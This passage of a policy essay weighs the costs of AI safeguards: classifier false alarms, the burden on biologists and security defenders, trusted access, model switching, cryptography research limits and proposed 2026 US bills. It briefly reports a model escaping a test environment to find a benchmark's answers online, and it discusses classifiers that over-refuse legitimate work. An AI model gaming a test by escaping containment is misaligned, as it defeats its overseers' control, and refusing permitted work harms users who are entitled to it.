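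There are about 526 false alarms for each harmful request stopped. Catching all 200 harmful requests would only lower the ratio to 500, because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. The false-alarm rate affects the ratio much more than the share of harmful requests caught.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's safeguards raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that a later version had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent in its first week of use. The table applies these published rates to the invented case, still assuming that the classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests.

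| False-alarm rate | Legitimate requests blocked | False alarms per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (invented) | 100,000 | 526 |
| 0.38% (2025 system) | 76,000 | 400 |
| 0.05% (2026 system) | 10,000 | 53 |

The published rates include any harmful requests that the classifiers rightly refused, but these are probably too few to matter. Fable 5's figure of under 5 percent doesn't belong in the table because it is a percentage of sessions, each of which can contain many requests. Its classifiers also cover many more subjects than the earlier ones, which blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

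Even with a ratio of 526 to one, a classifier may do more good than harm. If each false alarm costs a user $2 of time, 100,000 of them cost $200,000. A biological attack that killed 10,000 people would do $130 billion of harm at the $13 million per life used for American stairways. The classifier would then be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an attack by 1 in 650,000. If a typical false alarm cost $500 because it held up a scientist's work, the classifier would have to reduce the chance by 1 in 2,600. The cost of a false alarm and the reduction in the chance of an attack matter more than the ratio, but no one knows either of them well.

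The average can also hide that the last increase in strictness is wasteful, as it did with fire rules. If a company made the classifier in the example stricter, so that it caught 98 percent of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 1 percent of legitimate ones, the new version would stop six more harmful requests and block 100,000 more legitimate ones, or nearly 17,000 false alarms for each additional harmful request stopped. Anthropic makes this kind of choice when it sets what it calls a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. It made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier release. A wide margin also helps because someone who gets slightly past the classifier will still reach mostly harmless material.

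Blocking a request also does not necessarily prevent an attack, because most people who ask for something dangerous would probably never have carried out an attack, and some of the rest will look for help elsewhere.

### Biologists and security defenders

False alarms fall most heavily on people whose ordinary work resembles the danger. The safeguards tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but 26 percent of those from GPQA, which is written for specialists. If graduate-level questions like these made up one in every thousand of the 20 million requests, the safeguards would block about 5,200 of them. With an average false-alarm rate of 0.38 percent across all requests, the specialists would make 0.1 percent of the requests but receive about 7 percent of the false alarms.

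The study also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes and were just as hard to defeat. A company can therefore reduce some of the burden on specialists by spending more on its safeguards.

Fable 5's biology classifier made far fewer distinctions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including patients' questions about their symptoms or lab results. An update in August cut biology diversions by about 85 percent. Anthropic found that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, so most of the diversions since June had added little to safety. The company could not have known which ones until it had built a better classifier.

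Professional biologists gained much less from the update. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic wrote that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Even experts find many of these requests hard to classify. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

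Anthropic's own results give some idea of what outside biologists are missing. Its protein designers used Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to do parts of drug design about ten times faster. Nine of the 14 proteins they worked on yielded strong drug candidates. These are early steps in a process that includes years of clinical trials, so patients wouldn't get new medicines ten times sooner. But if a useful drug arrives even a few months late, a count of false alarms won't include the people who die waiting for it.

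Security staff have a similar problem, because defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and its successors tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect their requests to be diverted often. This is partly an offset, in the risk trade-off terms used earlier. If a hospital's security team gets a weaker answer and misses a flaw, the control has increased the risk of the kind of cyberattack it was meant to prevent. Anthropic publishes how often its classifiers trigger, but not how many flaws defenders miss as a result.

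Other users lose privacy. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The retention still affects a law firm or clinic that never triggers a classifier, and it creates a store of confidential material that someone could steal.

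People can object to these losses only if they notice them. At launch, Anthropic also secretly limited how well Fable 5 would help with AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers, developers and policy experts protested within hours, and that the company withdrew the policy by the next day. AI researchers are unusually good at detecting a weakened model and at getting a company's attention. A pharmacist or science teacher who got a secretly weakened answer might have assumed that the model was bad at chemistry.

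### Trusted access

A company can reduce the burden on specialists by vetting them and giving them a less restricted model. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected security teams and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it moved them to Mythos 5 and planned to add more organisations in consultation with the US government. OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

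For biology, Anthropic planned to start with a small number of researchers. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several models with looser safeguards for biological work.

In the earlier example, exempting every chemist with a graduate-level question would eliminate only about 7 percent of false alarms. But those false alarms are likely to do the most harm, so trusted access can greatly reduce the total harm while hardly changing the ratio. It can also reduce risk, because vetted users have given their names and have something to lose.

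Controls that limit AI access to vetted users leave out people who are hard to vet or not worth the trouble. A large bank can sign an agreement and assign staff to manage it. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may have no employer to vouch for them, even though a flaw in that software could expose thousands of companies. Graduate students and scientists in poor countries are in a similar position.

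The burden also depends on nationality. After the export controls, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners. A foreign hospital can suffer the same attack as an American one, but its security team may have to wait longer for the best tool to prevent it. American officials answer to American voters, so they have little reason to consider the effects of this delay abroad.

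### Moving to another model

A control prevents harm only to the extent that the blocked model is better than whatever an attacker would use instead. In the case that led to the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic found the difference was very small. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

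Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Officials may also have worried more about what else the technique could unlock than about those particular flaws, and three days after the model's launch they couldn't be sure what that was. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the suspension burdened every user while preventing little or no harm of the kind that prompted it.

Moonshot faced a different problem because it publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run a model on one's own computer. Once they are published, it can't recall them or screen what people ask the model. So before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well AI can exploit real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

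| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still made more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3 it would have made without them. Attackers could also switch to DeepSeek's open model, which scored 85.7 percent. If no other open model did better, Moonshot's restraint lowered the best score available to attackers by 4.8 points, from 90.5 to 85.7 percent. It would have achieved more if DeepSeek had done the same. A company that acts alone bears the whole commercial cost of its restraint, but some of the benefit is lost because its rivals haven't joined in.

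Removing a skill in training causes no false alarms, since no filter screens what passes between the user and the model. But it takes the skill away from defenders as well as attackers, and Moonshot can't restore it for a vetted hospital by switching off a filter. The damage to other work seems to have been small. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That score is weak evidence of how well the model finds and repairs security flaws, where a loss is most likely.

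The cuts might also make a model worse at escaping from a closed test environment, since they make it worse at hacking. K3 had escaped from one in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. But a test of exploiting software flaws for a user doesn't measure the ability to escape.

Legitimate users can switch models too, so switching reduces a control's burden on them as well as its effectiveness. A programmer whom Fable 5 diverts can try an open model and may lose only a little time. But switching also reduces safety, because once people run a model on their own machines, the company that made it can no longer see an attack developing. A classifier that drives away thousands of harmless users may also lead them to keep using a less protected model for everything else.

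### Limits on cryptography research

The argument over cryptography in December 2026 was about whether the labs should look for certain dangers at all. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and also saw no immediate threat.

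VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government had asked AI labs to pause work related to encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Secrecy makes a control's costs especially hard to count, because the people who bear them may not know the control exists.

The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and consulted the government on what to disclose, but they did not announce a pause in their statement. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended their own testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

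*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which codes are safe. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the view is long-standing among cryptographers.

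A pause could forgo useful security research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK wasn't protecting any production system, so the discovery did not harm users. If the weakness had been found after banks and governments had adopted the scheme, they would have had to replace it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because engineers are still choosing the next generation of them.

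The case for a pause is stronger when the code is already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, but a small hospital may take much longer, and a stolen or leaked method would endanger it in the meantime. Limiting publication addresses much of that risk. Limiting discovery as well makes sense only if other countries' researchers are unlikely to find the same weaknesses soon. If they are six months behind, a six-month pause gives up the whole lead and leaves the flaws in place.

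The labs argue that testing codes makes everyone safer, but they are making it harder for outsiders to do that testing with their models. A university cryptographer may lose access to the best tool for examining a new standard while the companies' own staff keep it. Trusted access could solve this, and cryptographers should be fairly easy to vet because most publish under their own names.

### Small developers

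Large AI companies can spread the cost of safeguards over many customers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. It also paid for outside testing and has promised round-the-clock monitoring of reports that someone has bypassed the classifiers. If a programme like this cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and half of revenue at one with $40 million.

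Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common way to rate how serious a bypass is. The first criterion is how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools, including weaker models, can't. This sensible test might have prevented the June suspension. Anthropic also wants governments to write rules on safeguards into law and apply them equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Equal rules would stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one. But if lawmakers extend them to smaller developers whose models add little to the danger, the rules could also protect the firms that drafted them, much as a pollution rule can protect the owners of existing plants.

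Firms that build products on other companies' models have less influence still. A start-up that sells a code-checking tool may find that, after an update, the underlying model diverts many more of its customers' requests. The start-up didn't choose the safeguard, can't adjust it, and may be too small to get into a trusted-access scheme.

### Why the controls may still be worth it

Anthropic's main defence of its biology safeguards is that misuse could be catastrophic. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to develop a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. American intelligence agencies think several countries probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare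 for AI-enabled attacks on targets including hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of those companies sell security services, but they also sell the models and would lose business if governments responded by restricting those models.

If the controls work, their benefits will be nearly invisible. No one can identify an epidemic that a classifier prevented, but any biologist can post a screenshot of a harmless question that it diverted. A company that listened only to complaints would therefore make its safeguards too weak. The second-stairway requirement has almost the opposite problem, because people notice fires but not flats that were never built.

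The false alarms also have to be compared with the alternative. Anthropic wrote that without a very broad biology classifier, it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a better one. A delay would have affected every session rather than fewer than one in 20, and the users whom the classifier diverted still got an answer from a capable model. By that comparison, the broad classifier clearly burdened users less, at least as a temporary measure.

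The argument from catastrophe for these controls is strongest in advanced virology, where one successful attack could kill a great many people and, if Anthropic's assessment is right, an attacker couldn't get the same help from another model. It is weak for routine debugging. Most software flaws can't cause a disaster, weaker models can find many of them, and the programmer the classifier diverts is often trying to fix a flaw.

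## Applying the two remedies to AI safety bodies

An AI safety body might publish a test result one month and press for a model's withdrawal the next. Testing whether a model helps people grow a dangerous virus places almost no burden on the public, while a ban on the model affects every biologist who would have used it. The duty to count costs and the review for other dangers should therefore depend on what the body is doing.

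### Matching the duty to the act

| Act | Duty to count costs | Cross-hazard review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test result | Consider only the harm that publication could do | Quick check that the details won't help attackers | A finding shouldn't change because it is inconvenient |
| Recommending a safeguard | Publish an estimate | Other agencies comment by a deadline, and the body must answer | Companies may adopt advice without examining it |
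| Delaying a release | Publish a short estimate, and justify any extension | Takes place during the delay, which ends automatically | The cost grows with time, but the delay is reversible |
| Forbidding a model | Justify the costs | Full outside review, with an elected politician deciding | The losses are largest and hardest to see |

Testers should report what they find, whatever it costs the company. If they had to weigh lost sales before reporting that a model helps hackers, no one could trust the result. But they need to consider the danger of publication, because a report that explains exactly how to get past a safeguard will help attackers. Testers should also publish reassuring results. If only alarming ones appear, ministers will get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate.

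A recommendation can have more influence than its legal status suggests, as model fire codes do. An institute that recommends a safeguard should therefore estimate how many legitimate requests the safeguard would block and what the people making them would lose. But the institute shouldn't have to prove that the benefits justify the costs, because the company can still refuse. Requiring that proof can also delay a good measure for years, as it probably did with the American standard for portable generators.

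A delay is justified only if someone learns something during it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that might turn out to cause a disaster. It finds that society should generally adopt the technology gradually, because waiting gives people time to learn how dangerous it is before they depend on it. Joshua Gans objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people may discover the harms mainly by using AI, in which case faster adoption can be better, especially if it is reversible.

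The right remedy probably depends on the danger. Testers can find out before release whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus, and waiting until after release to learn this would risk an epidemic. But they can't easily predict how often a coding assistant will make expensive mistakes in ordinary offices, so a long delay before release would teach them little.

A delay should end automatically unless the body justifies an extension. Time should count towards the delay only while testers have the access they need. Otherwise, a company could defeat the review by cooperating slowly.

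The duty should be strongest for a ban, but officials sometimes have to act before they can finish an analysis. The US government moved against Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. A law could allow an emergency order that lapses after, say, 30 days unless the body publishes its reasons, including its estimate of what users are losing. The same duty should apply to a decision to lift a ban.

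### A break-even sum for a catastrophe

A body that has to justify the cost of a ban can at least start with a break-even analysis.

Suppose a control on AI models costs $2 billion a year, and the catastrophe it might prevent would do $10 trillion of harm. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. At $13 million per life, the harm is equivalent to about 770,000 deaths. The control is worth its cost if

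reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe > $2 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 5,000.

Lowering the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250 would be just enough. If the chance were only 1 in 100,000 to begin with, even eliminating the danger would be worth no more than $100 million a year.

No one could observe whether the control had reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability of going ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0 percent. If the control cuts it to 1 in 1,250, the probability is 99.2 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the control had worked. Officials could look at near misses and tests of how much a model helps attackers, but turning these into a yearly probability takes a lot of guesswork.

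The $2 billion may also leave out the largest cost, the lives that AI could have saved. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Anthropic profits from optimism about AI, but the essay called for slower progress. If the control delayed new medicines and 1,000 more people died each year as a result, its yearly cost would rise by $13 billion.

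The control might also increase another danger. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Suppose the control raised the annual probability of a different, equally large catastrophe by 1 in 10,000.

| Effects counted | Reduction needed in the yearly chance of the target catastrophe |
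|---|---|
| $2 billion cost only | 1 in 5,000 |
| Cost and the increase in another danger | 1 in 3,333 |
| Cost and 1,000 deaths a year from delayed medicines | 1 in 667 |
| All three | 1 in 625 |

Counting all the costs, including forgone benefits, makes the required reduction eight times as large. Assuming a worse catastrophe makes it smaller. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, a reduction of 1 in 50,000 is enough to cover the $2 billion. A single-hazard agency could therefore pass a break-even test by describing a bad enough disaster and leaving out the forgone benefits. This was not possible for England's second staircases, because fire records limited how much harm could be assumed, but AI safety bodies have no such record.

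### Can a large enough loss settle the question?

Some economists think that ordinary cost-benefit tests fail altogether when extreme losses are possible. The best-known argument for this is in Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people when their income falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. Suppose also that each of these disasters is 50 times less likely than the one before.

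| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.4 |

The last column shows how much each disaster adds to the expected value of a dollar set aside for the future. The figure doubles at every step, so the total has no limit, and in theory people today should give up almost everything to leave a little more for the survivors. If each disaster were 200 times less likely than the one before, the figure would halve at every step and the total would be finite.

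Economists say that a risk has a "fat tail" when the chance of a disaster shrinks too slowly, as disasters get larger, for the total expected harm to settle at a finite value. Weitzman showed that fat tails arise naturally when people have to estimate a risk from limited data, because ordinary years provide little evidence about extreme ones. There is even less data on AI catastrophes than on climate catastrophes, so the argument seems to apply at least as well to AI.

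Weitzman accepted that there must be some limit on how much a catastrophe counts, rather than concluding that society should spend everything it has. The result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit, so he advised economists not to present cost-benefit estimates for such risks as precise.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. In particular, the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as income approaches zero. People would then pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, but societies live with a small risk from asteroids, for example, without devoting much of their income to it. Robert Pindyck made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). Once the value of an extra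 dollar has a limit, a fat tail no longer produces an infinite answer, and a risk without a fat tail can even justify more spending than one with a fat tail.

Nordhaus also argued that governments can learn and tighten their policies as the climate warms. That argument is less reassuring for AI. Small cyberattacks happen all the time and officials can count them, so they will probably give some warning of larger ones. But an engineered epidemic might spread round the world before anyone could change a rule.

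A more serious problem with using Weitzman's argument to guide AI policy is that it can support both sides. If a pause would make some other catastrophe more likely, and that risk also has a fat tail, pausing and not pausing both have an unlimited expected loss and the argument can't rank them. Even with finite losses, the dangers have to be considered together. Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe that would be worth the cost of preventing on its own. Paying to prevent one leaves people poorer, which changes how much they should pay to prevent the next. A body responsible for AI alone has no reason to make this adjustment.

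Sunstein reached a middle position. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible danger without waiting for proof. He argued that precautions create dangers too, so a government that applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. But in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he accepted that governments should sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst case. This makes most sense when the worst case is terrible, no one can put a probability on it, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much or create a comparable danger.

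Some AI controls meet Sunstein's conditions more easily than others. Identity checks for people who want detailed help with dangerous viruses probably meet them, because the burden is modest and it is hard to see how the checks could cause a catastrophe. A worldwide pause on AI is much harder to justify under these conditions, because it would give up potentially enormous benefits and, if Amodei is right about authoritarian states, create a danger comparable to the one it is meant to prevent.

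### What economists have calculated for AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, tries to quantify the trade-off by modelling a society that can use AI to grow much faster but risks extinction by doing so. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The acceptable risk falls sharply if extra income matters less to people who are already rich. It rises again if AI also cures diseases, because people are then trading one risk of death for another. These results depend so much on assumptions about preferences that an agency could hardly use them to approve or reject an AI model. But they show that agencies can't treat lives saved by AI as a minor addition to the commercial benefits.

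In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with Covid-19, for which he estimates the United States gave up about 4 percent of its yearly output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, or 150 times the cost of the control in the invented example.

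This is a strong argument for paying for safety research, as long as the research works, but a weaker one for any particular restriction. Research spending doesn't stop a biologist from using a model, as a restriction could, and Jones's figure doesn't help an official decide whether one more restriction would reduce the risk enough.

### What the 2026 proposals would have someone prove

American legislators and companies have proposed very different standards for stopping a model. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, both from members of the House. None of the three has become law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous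 models.

| Proposal | What would stop or delay a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Lack of government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision that it is unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | A government decision that it is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
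| Anthropic's leaked draft | Proof to a judge of an imminent catastrophe | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |
| Amodei's proposed wait | Nothing beyond its being much stronger than earlier models | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company |

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as American law does with a company that wants to sell a new drug. A model would stay off the market while the evidence was unclear. That protects the public from an unknown danger, but it also makes the people who would have benefited wait, and they may never learn what they missed.

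The SAFE AI draft would let government evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally, as well as before release. This matters because a model can cause harm, or help build a more dangerous successor, before the public sees it. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

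Anthropic's draft bill sets a far higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. There would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

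This test can give the wrong answer even by a simple count of expected losses. Suppose one model has a 90 percent chance of causing a cyberattack that does $1.1 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected losses are $990 million and $2 billion. A judge could suspend the first model but probably not the second, because few people would call a danger imminent when the odds against it are thousands to one. If blocking either model would cost $1.5 billion, the judge would have the power to stop only the one that is worth keeping. More generally, blocking a model is worthwhile when

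chance of catastrophe > cost of blocking the model ÷ harm from the catastrophe.

The greater the possible harm, the lower the chance that justifies action. A fixed requirement of imminence ignores this.

Critics made a related objection to the draft's bar on any other department or agency suspending a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put its existing proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas about slowing development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this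 explanation and finds it inadequate, because a company's opening offer shapes the compromise that follows.

Anthropic still had a reasonable complaint about the present system. The June export controls on Fable 5 followed what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls", and a judge might have asked for better evidence. But the draft would protect against hasty decisions by making it hard to act against any unlikely catastrophe, however large. An emergency order with a short time limit would also protect against hasty decisions, at much less risk.

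In his November essay, Amodei goes further than his company's draft. He proposes that after building a much stronger model, a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. No one would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Because the wait is limited in advance, it is easier to defend than an open-ended delay.

The wait could still slow development substantially if it applied to every generation of models. If a company would otherwise take 180 days to build each one, adding 60 days would cut its pace by a quarter, and adding 90 would cut it by a third. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with the older model and customers might still be able to use the new one. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mostly on what testers do with it, because 90 days of serious testing could uncover a hidden fault, while waiting alone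 would teach the developer nothing.

### Which proposals count the other side

Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills nor the SAFE AI sponsors' statement describes a duty to weigh the benefits lost by blocking a model. The sponsors promise due process, which would give a fair hearing to the company but not to its users. Anthropic's $1 billion threshold covers only the harm a model might do, so a judge who found an imminent risk of $1.1 billion in damage would have no obvious reason to ask whether the model was also saving lives in hospitals.

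The bills do make some difference to who pays for harm. The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Amodei wants to keep existing liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that following the new rules shouldn't excuse a company from that liability. Liability makes a company consider harm to strangers that it might otherwise ignore. But no one can sue a company or a regulator because a medicine arrived later than it could have, so liability pushes only towards caution. It also loses its effect in a true catastrophe, when the damage would far exceed what any company could pay.

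Amodei gives the most attention to other dangers, including lost medical progress and the risk from authoritarian states, and he proposes a limited wait partly to avoid making them worse. But his proposal would not require the officials who administer it to consider those dangers. Under the SAFE AI draft, officials could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and they would have to decide for themselves how much weight to give the downsides of a slower pace.

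Congress could close this gap without requiring a precise estimate. It could require the regulator to publish, with every order that lasts more than a month, how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the order to break even, what main benefits people would lose, and what other dangers the order might increase. Officials would then have to defend their guesses openly. A court could check that they had made these disclosures honestly without deciding whether 1 in 5,000 was the right number. The judges who cancelled the window-blind rule over its cost figures would have had much more trouble reviewing an order to prevent an AI catastrophe, because there are no reliable figures to check.

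### Who could act as reviewer

The White House's OIRA is the obvious candidate to review general safety standards. But it reviews rules, and an order that stops a single model probably wouldn't count as one. OIRA might therefore spend months reviewing a modest reporting requirement, yet never review a decision to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

Other agencies could speak for some of the people who lose. Health officials could estimate how a biology restriction would affect drug research, and the officials who help hospitals and power companies defend their networks could estimate how limits on hacking ability would affect that work. Experience with American dams suggests that this works better when the regulator must answer the other agencies' comments. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could ask for comments through the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy between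 departments. Ordinary programmers and patients abroad would still have no department to represent them.

The evaluators in the bills are less suitable. They would know the models best, especially if they worked inside the companies, but their job would be to look for the target dangers. An evaluator who had cleared a model would also find it awkward to decide later whether the test had been too lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may still be reluctant to upset its client. Peers complained about the same weakness when English builders chose their own inspectors.

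Any reviewer will also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a test before release has force only if the US centre can keep up with new models. It argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. If the staff can't keep up, releases will be delayed, as applications to England's building regulator were.

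If an AI regulator runs out of time to review a model, the law has to specify whether the company can release it. For most models, release by default seems right, because delay has drawbacks and officials can still act later. For a model whose weights the company plans to publish, the default should be to wait if early tests show a serious danger, since no one can recall the weights once they are public. In either case, a minister or the Commerce Secretary should have to decide publicly whether to extend the delay, with the cross-hazard reviewer's comments published alongside the decision.
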